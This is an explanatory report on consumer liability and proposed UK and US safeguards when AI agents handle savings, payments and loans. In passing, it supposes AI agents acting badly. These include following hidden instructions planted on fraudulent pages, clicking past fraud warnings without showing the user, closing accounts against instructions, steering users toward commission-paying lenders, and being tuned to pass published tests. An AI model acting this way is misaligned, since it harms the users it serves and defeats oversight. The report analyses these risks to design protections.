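Citi's terms hold the customer responsible if an outside agent such as Muse misreads an instruction and sends $2,000 to the wrong payee. The clause doesn't cover AI tools that Citi provides. This gives customers a sensible reason to prefer the bank's agent, even if that agent would never move their savings to a rival.

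*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that PNC and Citizens say they won't reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even if they were mistakes. Citing the news site TechCrunch, it also reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. Wells Fargo gives a milder warning that it may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own.

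Within weeks, regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California is looking into whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

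### Two ways to get a refund in Britain

British customers have more protection, because UK law also covers many people whom criminals trick into making a payment themselves. Most of the UK's rules on authentication and liability would apply to an agent unchanged, although Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes the rules as "being tested in real time".

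Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. Otherwise the bank must refund her by the end of the next business day, and can normally make her bear at most £35 of the loss. She loses this protection if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed to keep her security details safe, intentionally or through gross negligence. The FCA takes gross negligence to mean "a very significant degree of carelessness".

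A customer who gives an agent her password does so on purpose, so her bank can argue that she intentionally broke her duty to keep it safe. The bank then doesn't need to show that she was careless. But if the bank skipped the second identity check that the law requires for most online payments, it must generally refund her unless she committed fraud.

Using a licensed payment firm is safer. The firm never needs her password, and if it starts a payment she didn't approve, her bank has to refund her before recovering the money from the firm.

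At level 2, though, she will probably have approved the payment to the fake bank in her own banking app, which makes it authorised. Until recently, she would have depended largely on her bank's goodwill or a voluntary code for a refund. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer within the UK. The limit was £85,000 when the rules began, well above £20,000. The bank can deduct up to £100 and normally has five business days to pay, but it can pause that period to investigate. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

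The rules don't cover payments abroad, and the bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring a specific warning about the payment. If the agent clicked past that warning without showing it to her, the bank might argue that letting software answer fraud warnings was itself grossly negligent. She could reply that she can't have ignored a warning she never saw. The gross negligence exception doesn't apply to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

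A user whose agent acts alone, at level 3, could be protected by neither set of rules. Her bank might say that she authorised the payment by telling the agent to move her savings. It might also say that the payment wasn't a scam, because the rules require the criminal to deceive a consumer and he deceived only the software. She would answer that he deceived her by deceiving something she relied on. Her view seems fairer, but it requires a loose reading of the rules.

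The legal label matters far more to her than anything the agent did. The table shows how much of a $20,000 or £20,000 loss she would bear.

| How the law classifies the payment to the fake bank | Most she would lose |
|---|---|
| US, unauthorised and reported within two business days | $50 |
| US, unauthorised and reported later | $500 |
| US, authorised | $20,000 |
| UK, unauthorised, with her security duties met | £35 |
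| UK, authorised, but a scam the rules cover | £100 |
| UK, outside both sets of rules | £20,000 |

The British refund rules do little for the saver who paid the £395 penalty, because nobody stole anything and the Payment Services Regulations don't normally cover fixed-term accounts. Her bank must still follow the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for consumers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The bank should therefore make the penalty clear before closing the account. If it showed the warning and the agent clicked past it, the bank has probably met this duty.

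### What a user loses outside the perimeter

The Consumer Duty binds only firms inside the regulatory perimeter, which covers activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation. It would help her more if it also applied to the agent's supplier, since breaking a fixed term for a slightly higher rate is an easy mistake to foresee.

Helping someone choose an ordinary savings account generally falls outside FCA regulation in Britain. Arranging insurance, introducing borrowers to lenders, starting payments and collecting data from payment accounts are usually regulated. The supplier of a general-purpose assistant can therefore recommend a savings account without FCA authorisation and leave the regulated parts to a licensed partner. In the penalty case, the assistant might have made the mistake even though the partner fetched the data correctly.

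Whether the agent's supplier is authorised matters when she complains. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms free of charge. It decides what is fair and reasonable, which gives it more freedom than a court, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The Ombudsman would hear her complaint about an agent in her bank's app. If a general assistant with no authorisation had given the same advice, she would have to take the supplier to court over £395 or accept the loss. She can't sue anyone solely for breaching the Consumer Duty.

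A consumer who uses a general assistant keeps her rights against her own bank. If she approves a payment to a fake bank that ChatGPT recommended, her bank must consider reimbursing her, and she can complain to the ombudsman if it refuses.

The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, a separate protection, insures savers' deposits if an authorised bank fails, but people may well expect too much of it. It doesn't cover losses from bad choices or money in a fake bank, because that bank was never authorised. It also doesn't generally cover customers of a payment firm that goes bust, although such firms have to keep customers' money separate from their own.

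Only about two in five people correctly identify the protection they have. A saver who wrongly thinks the ombudsman covers her assistant may hand over more control than she otherwise would. The opposite mistake can be just as expensive, since someone who thinks using an AI cancelled her rights may not claim a £20,000 refund her bank owes her.

### Can she claim from the agent's supplier?

Under a supplier's contract, the user can usually recover little. OpenAI's US terms in 2025, for instance, limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. If those terms were enforceable, a user on the free plan who lost $20,000 could recover at most $100.

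In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and the business can't contract out of that duty. Courts can also strike out unfair terms. A supplier would struggle to show reasonable care if its agent closed a fixed-term account early without checking for a penalty. It would have a better defence if its agent chose a fake bank after checking the FCA register, and the bank's website had copied a real firm's details. Users of free agents are in a weaker position, because the Act's quality standards for digital content generally apply only when someone has paid.

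American regulators can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a supplier calls its product the user's agent but secretly favours lenders that pay the supplier, the Consumer Bankers Association thinks regulators could treat that as deception. That would help a borrower steered to a more expensive loan, but only if a regulator took up the case.

In American law, agents owe their clients duties of loyalty, care and disclosure, and must usually get a client's consent to a conflict of interest. The standard definition assumes that an agent is a person or a business that can agree to act for someone, so it is unclear whether an AI tool qualifies. Yet most American states have adopted a 1999 model law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. An AI agent could therefore commit a consumer to a two-year fixed term that she never read, while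 the agent's supplier denies owing her the loyalty that a human broker would.

Negligence and product liability claims are unlikely to help consumers much when their losses are purely financial. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for such losses unless the defendant took on responsibility for the advice, and suppliers routinely tell users not to treat answers as financial advice. The UK's product liability law covers injury and damage to private property, which doesn't include money sent to a criminal. A new EU directive extends strict liability to software sold from 9 December 2026, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses either.

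Consumers can win claims over what a chatbot tells them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had made travel plans relying on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling helps customers misled by their bank's own agent more than those misled by an independent supplier's agent, because the independent supplier has not sold them the account and has usually disclaimed responsibility for the advice.

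Regulation E may offer Americans another way to claim. A company that isn't a bank still counts as a "financial institution" if it issues the customer a means of access to her account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. It must then investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers, as a bank does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists the duties of payment providers that don't hold the customer's account as an issue developers need to consider. A supplier that issued the customer a payment card or code could easily meet the definition, but one that only stored her existing password probably wouldn't, even though that method is riskier.

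Even a valid claim may not be worth bringing. Many online services require individual arbitration and ban class actions, and participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims on those terms. If an agent made the same $395 mistake for 10,000 users, their combined loss would be almost $4 million, enough to interest a law firm in a class action. With class actions banned, each user would have to bring a $395 claim alone against one of the largest companies in the world.

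### Proving what happened

A customer with a strong legal case may still be unable to show what went wrong. Suppose she says she told her agent to leave the fixed-term account alone, but the bank's records show only a correct login and a request to close it. Citi's agreement makes the bank's records conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary", and the agent's supplier is likely to hold that evidence.

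A consumer's instructions may be less clear than she remembers. She might have written "don't touch my fixed account" in March and "move everything to the best rate" in October. Which message counts is partly a matter of interpretation, and the agent may have relied on a summary in its memory instead of either one. If she has deleted the conversation, she may have lost her best evidence of what she asked for.

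The pages the agent read are even harder to recover. A fraudster can take down his website within hours, or show one page to software and another to people. Without a saved copy, nobody can tell whether the agent followed hidden instructions or relied on an advertised rate, and in the US that difference could decide whether she gets $20,000 back.

She may also need to know which model acted. Suppliers update models often, and the same model can respond differently to the same request. If she repeats her instruction a month later and the agent refuses to break the account, that doesn't prove it refused the first time. A useful record would include the model version, the supplier's instructions to it, the pages it saw and each action it took. Muse's record of its actions would help with the last item.

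The law makes her task somewhat easier. In the US, a bank can't delay its investigation until the customer sends more information. In the UK, a record that someone used her login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. But these rules apply to disputes with the bank. In a claim against the supplier, she would normally have to prove her case using records that the supplier holds.

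Banks can also fairly complain that customers may falsely blame their agents. A customer who chose the higher rate herself and regrets the £395 penalty can say her agent chose it. Another can send £20,000 to a friend and report that the agent was hijacked. According to Albu, Bank of America told CNBC in October that it was working with agent suppliers to prevent cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved. Good records would support honest claims and expose false ones, but they could also be used as evidence against the supplier that keeps them.

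## Which safeguards are proposed, and would they work?

Records help after a loss, but most of the other proposed safeguards try to prevent the loss or limit its size. Few of them are law yet. In Britain, the main proposals are the seven recommendations Mills made to the FCA in July 2026. He thinks the existing rules are broadly sound and that the FCA should adapt them rather than replace them. When the FCA published his review, its chair, Ashley Alder, defended the regulator's reliance on general principles but didn't commit it to any particular recommendation. By October the FCA was incorporating six of the seven into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

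Other British regulators have also started from existing law. The FCA, the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how current rules apply to personal agents and how the four will cooperate as use grows. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF complained that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

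### Verified agents with limited permission

Mills wants the FCA to lead work on a framework for identifying agents and giving them limited permissions that the user can withdraw. The bank could check an agent's authority when the agent makes a request, without asking the user to log in again. This would help banks tell agents from thieves and would give an agent less power than a shared password does.

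At present the UK has no register of companies that operate agents. Payments companies are building one set of identity systems and business software companies another, and Mills notes that the two don't work together. He gives the FCA four options:

- write a dedicated protocol for agents in finance
- build standards for agents into open finance, the planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance, pensions and investments
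- agree principles with regulators abroad
- develop one protocol for the whole British economy with other regulators

Mills prefers the open finance route because it would cover products that payment protocols leave out, but agents may spread before the standards are ready. Companies could move faster by adopting a commercial standard, though he warns that a bank could technically comply while giving outside agents as little access as possible. The saver's agent would then have a valid identity but be unable to do anything useful with it.

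AI agents can handle transactions on a large scale. Mills reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week in February 2026. But Alipay runs its own payment system, whereas a switch needs cooperation from the bank that is losing the customer.

Limited permission also depends on people setting sensible limits, and phone apps are a discouraging precedent. *Android Permissions* (Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of people paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all the questions about what the permissions meant. Defaults will therefore matter a lot. A good default for savings would let the agent move money only between accounts in the user's own name at authorised banks. That would preserve nearly all of the £300 a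 year the saver stands to gain and stop a hijacked agent from paying a stranger.

### Approval, spending limits and delays

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's consumer guidance describes the two main ways to control an agent: approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. The FCA followed this on 30 November with examples of good and poor practice for firms, and said that agents need clear limits (O’Hanlon (2026), *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

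Asking for approval at every step would bring back much of the effort that agents are meant to remove. It makes more sense to use stricter checks for steps that are harder to undo.

| Step | Can the user undo it? | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing accounts | Nothing to undo | None |
| Moving cash between her own instant-access accounts | Yes | A limit on the amount, and a message afterwards |
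| Paying someone new | Often not | Approval in her bank's app, and perhaps a delay |
| Closing a fixed-term account early | Usually not | Approval of a screen that shows the penalty |
| Replacing an insurance policy | Not always on the same terms | Approval of the changes in cover |

The obvious objection is that people will click "approve" without reading. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, examined a similar problem using more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users ignored 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which were common and often false alarms, but only 18% of warnings that a site was trying to steal their details. In Firefox, the figures were 33% and 9%. People do respond to warnings, then, but their response depends heavily on how rare and well designed the warnings are.

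A less obvious cost is that users may ignore good requests too. For a single switch, asking for approval is worthwhile on average when:

chance the switch is bad × chance she spots it × loss > chance the switch is good × chance she ignores it × gain

Suppose a £10,000 transfer would earn a saver £300 if the bank is real and lose everything if it is fake. If she would spot half of the fakes but leave 40% of good requests unanswered, requiring her approval saves her money on average only when more than about 2.3% of proposed switches are fakes. If reminders cut the unanswered share to 10%, the figure falls to about 0.6%. Most people would want approval even at somewhat lower rates of fakes, because losing £10,000 hurts far more than missing £300 thirty-three times. Even so, approval looks like a poor check on a transfer to a well-known bank and a good one on a payment to a company that opened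 last month.

Spending limits would cost savers very little. If the agent could move only £2,000 a day, transferring £10,000 would take five days and the saver would lose about £1.60 in interest. The limit would work well against a hijacking that she notices on the first day, but it would do almost nothing against a fake bank that shows her a growing balance, because the agent would keep sending £2,000 a day until the money ran out.

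Delays have the same weakness, although they give banks and other victims time to report a fraud. A two-week wait would cost her about £11.50. British consumers already have 14 days to cancel many financial products they buy online, but cancelling the new product doesn't always restore the old one. An agent should therefore leave a fixed-term account or insurance policy in place until the user is sure about its replacement.

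### Records the user can produce

Mills wants the FCA to develop standards for audit trails that show what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. A consumer could use this record in a complaint, and the regulator could search thousands of records for patterns, such as an agent that repeatedly exits fixed-term products early.

A simple record can decide a case. Jake Moffatt, who won against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice, had kept a screenshot of the advice. A user can't take screenshots of what an agent does while she is asleep, so the supplier would have to create the record.

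British data protection law already entitles people to a copy of their personal data, usually within a month of asking. The copy should include the user's messages, but may not include the model version or the supplier's confidential instructions. The supplier could also have altered the record. Software can make changes detectable by computing a short code from each entry when it is made and sending the code to the bank. If anyone later changes the entry, it will no longer match the code.

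The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A full log would contain the user's balances and payments and the pages her agent read, which a fraudster would want. She could keep the detailed log on her own device and leave only the codes with the bank, but if she lost the device, she might lose the log too.

### Authorising companies that run agents

The main point of the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is that a company's label doesn't decide whether it needs a licence. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that the regulator is already talking to companies that plan to offer personal agents in Britain. Some will need authorisation at launch, and others will need it later.

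Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists activities that may require FCA authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA also told regulated firms to prepare for customers' AI agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what it may do and how its user can get help. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what liabilities they would take on.

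This changes little for the recommendation of a savings account, which remains unregulated. Mills wanted the FCA to study general-purpose assistants within three to six months of his report, so by January 2027 at the latest. The study would cover how people use them, what harm results, and whether the FCA should change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave the perimeter as it is. Meanwhile, the FCA expects AI companies to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their financial information. The eBook experiment gives little reason to expect much from disclaimers, since a warning and labels barely weakened the chatbot's influence.

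Authorisation would do more, because it could make suppliers follow the Consumer Duty and let users take complaints to the ombudsman. It could also shut out small suppliers. If compliance cost £500,000 a year, a company with 10 million users would pay 5p per user, while one with 20,000 would pay £25, which is more than many savers with small balances would gain from switching.

Evidence on American mortgage brokers suggests that this risk is real. *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter* (2007), by Morris Kleiner and Richard Todd, compared states with different licensing rules. States that required brokers to post a larger financial bond or hold more capital tended to have fewer brokers, more foreclosures and a higher share of expensive loans. Other differences between the states may explain some of this, but the results don't support the case for strict licensing.

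Established firms don't all want more rules. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, argued that new regulation and guidance on agents "should not be introduced prematurely". PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed Mills's interest in the regulatory perimeter partly because it wants "a level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. That request is fair if an assistant does the same job as an adviser, but it would be a poor reason to impose an adviser's full compliance costs on software that compares insured savings accounts.

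A narrower option is probably better for simple products. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without fully authorising every company. The FCA could then require any agent that recommends savings accounts to check the register of authorised firms and tell users which providers it searched. Agents that arrange loans or insurance, where mistakes cost more, would still need a licence.

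Suppliers that operate in several countries can't expect one set of rules. Mills predicts that there will be no international consensus on AI regulation by 2030. The EU has a general AI law with extra duties for uses such as credit scoring. Singapore relies on voluntary guidance and toolkits developed with firms, and Japan's approach is also voluntary. The US has light federal regulation and a growing variety of state laws.

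### A duty of loyalty

A licence alone doesn't stop an agent from favouring whoever pays its supplier. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and researchers at Stanford University are working on "loyal agents", which would put the user's interests ahead of the supplier's. The project covers both the law and ways to build and test such agents.

One proposed safeguard, a legal duty of loyalty to users, predates these agents. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect sensitive information about people should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company funded by advertising can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They also feared that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from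 limiting the power of the largest platforms. Their objection about loyalty applies fully to a free agent paid by lenders, but less to one funded by subscriptions.

Financial advice offers some direct evidence. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states that did and did not require some sellers to act loyally towards clients. The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, a modest gain of $25 a year on $10,000. They also concluded that the duty improved advice and didn't merely raise sellers' costs.

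Whether a duty deters steering depends on enforcement. In the earlier example, the agent's supplier could earn an extra £80 by recommending a loan that costs the borrower £60 more. If one in five such borrowers finds out and leaves, and each was worth £200 in future profit, steering costs the supplier an average of £40. Having to refund those who find out raises this to £52, which is still less than the £80 it earns. To be deterred, the supplier would need to expect a further penalty of at least £140 for each case discovered. Few borrowers will sue over £60, so a regulator would have to impose the penalty.

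In Britain the CMA can already do some of this. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. A supplier that promised the best loan while secretly ranking by commission would be an obvious target. Mills suggests that the FCA should seek similar direct powers. The CMA also published research and guidance for businesses, *Agentic AI and consumers*, in March 2026. At an event described in DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, the CMA's Karen Croxson stressed that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do.

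A strict duty of loyalty could remove some useful products. JPMorgan's Smart Cash, for example, doesn't fully meet that standard, but it could still give a passive customer most of the available gain. Requiring the bank to state plainly that such a tool searches only one bank would protect that customer better than forcing the bank to withdraw it.

### Limits on commission

Banning commission would remove the incentive to steer consumers towards products that pay it. Britain banned it for investment advice at the end of 2012, and in 2014 the consultancy Europe Economics found that advisers were selling fewer of the products that had paid high commissions. But customers had to pay for advice directly, and in a 2016 review the Treasury and the FCA raised concerns that people with small sums were going without it.

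Software costs much less than an adviser, so a ban might do less damage here. But agents that are free to use would need another source of income, and their suppliers might turn to advertising or selling data.

A useful compromise would be to let the supplier keep a fixed fee, say £40, from any loan and require it to pass the rest of the commission to the borrower. The loan that costs £600 carries a £40 commission, so the borrower gets nothing back. The one that costs £660 carries a £120 commission, so she gets £80 back and her real cost falls to £580, which makes it the cheaper loan. Because the supplier earns the same either way, lenders would have little reason to go on paying higher commissions and might cut interest rates instead. Regulators would still need to watch for needless switches.

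### Testing before and after updates

Mills recommends that the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI, build its own ability to assess models used in finance, though he doesn't want it to certify them. He also says firms need to keep monitoring models in use, because a single check before launch can miss later changes in behaviour, like the one in the mock-shop experiment.

Testing for rare errors takes many trials. A tester would need roughly 2,300 trial switches with each of the old and new versions of an agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious mistakes from 1% to 2% of switches. Running these 4,600 trials with human mystery shoppers would be impractical, but automated trials at 50p each would cost about £2,300 in total, which is trivial for a large supplier.

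Making the tests resemble real life is harder. A supplier could tune its agent to do well on a published set of questions, so an independent tester should use ordinary accounts, change the questions, and include fake banks and lenders that pay high commissions. It should also test the whole product, because the supplier's instructions or product data can make an otherwise well-behaved model behave badly.

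Delaying an update for testing can also harm users if the update fixes a weakness that criminals are already exploiting. Suppliers could release urgent fixes at once and test them afterwards, but hold back updates that change how the agent ranks products until they have been tested.

### Sharing the losses

A user with a good claim may still wait months while her bank and the agent's supplier blame each other. Under a shared liability scheme, the bank would refund her quickly and then recover some or all of the money from the supplier, depending on who was at fault. Mills asks the FCA to clarify who is responsible for what, though he doesn't set out such a scheme. He warns that if a bank can't tell who will pay for an outside agent's mistake, it will sensibly require the customer to confirm every step herself. Unclear liability therefore blocks level 3 agents even when they work well.

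The classic evidence that liability changes behaviour comes from cash machines. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson described how American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer wrong, whereas British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money better. The banks that now hold customers liable for every agent error risk becoming careless in the same way.

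Refunding users' losses could cost little. If one user in 5,000 lost £10,000 each year, full refunds would cost £2 per user a year. Some people would be less careful if they expected a refund, but a £100 excess, like the one in Britain's rules on refunding scam victims, would limit that.

Open-source agents are the main difficulty, because someone who runs one on her own laptop may have no supplier to share the loss. Banks could accept only agents whose suppliers belong to the scheme, but that would push people towards a few large companies. A user could instead buy insurance for her agent, or accept that her bank will refund only losses below a low daily limit.

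### A public-interest service

Mills's last recommendation is a free AI service for people who can't or won't pay for a good commercial one. The FCA would bring together the Treasury, consumer groups, financial firms and the Money and Pensions Service, the public body that provides free money guidance. He suggests it could cover savings, pensions, debt advice, scams and how to seek redress. It would mainly inform and guide people, so it wouldn't complete a switch for the saver with £10,000.

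It could still be useful as a second opinion that earns no commission. Even people who never used it might benefit if commercial suppliers knew that anyone could check their recommendations for free. To do this well, the service would need current prices from the whole market, including providers that stay off comparison sites.

Public backing doesn't guarantee people will respond. In Ofgem's first energy trial, letters from the regulator prompted far fewer switches than letters from households' own supplier. The service would also need steady funding to keep up with commercial models, and someone would have to be accountable for its errors. Mills leaves open whether public bodies should build it, pay an outside company to do so, or combine existing services. The cheapest start might be a tool that does one job, such as checking a savings offer against the FCA register and current rates before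 anyone sends money.
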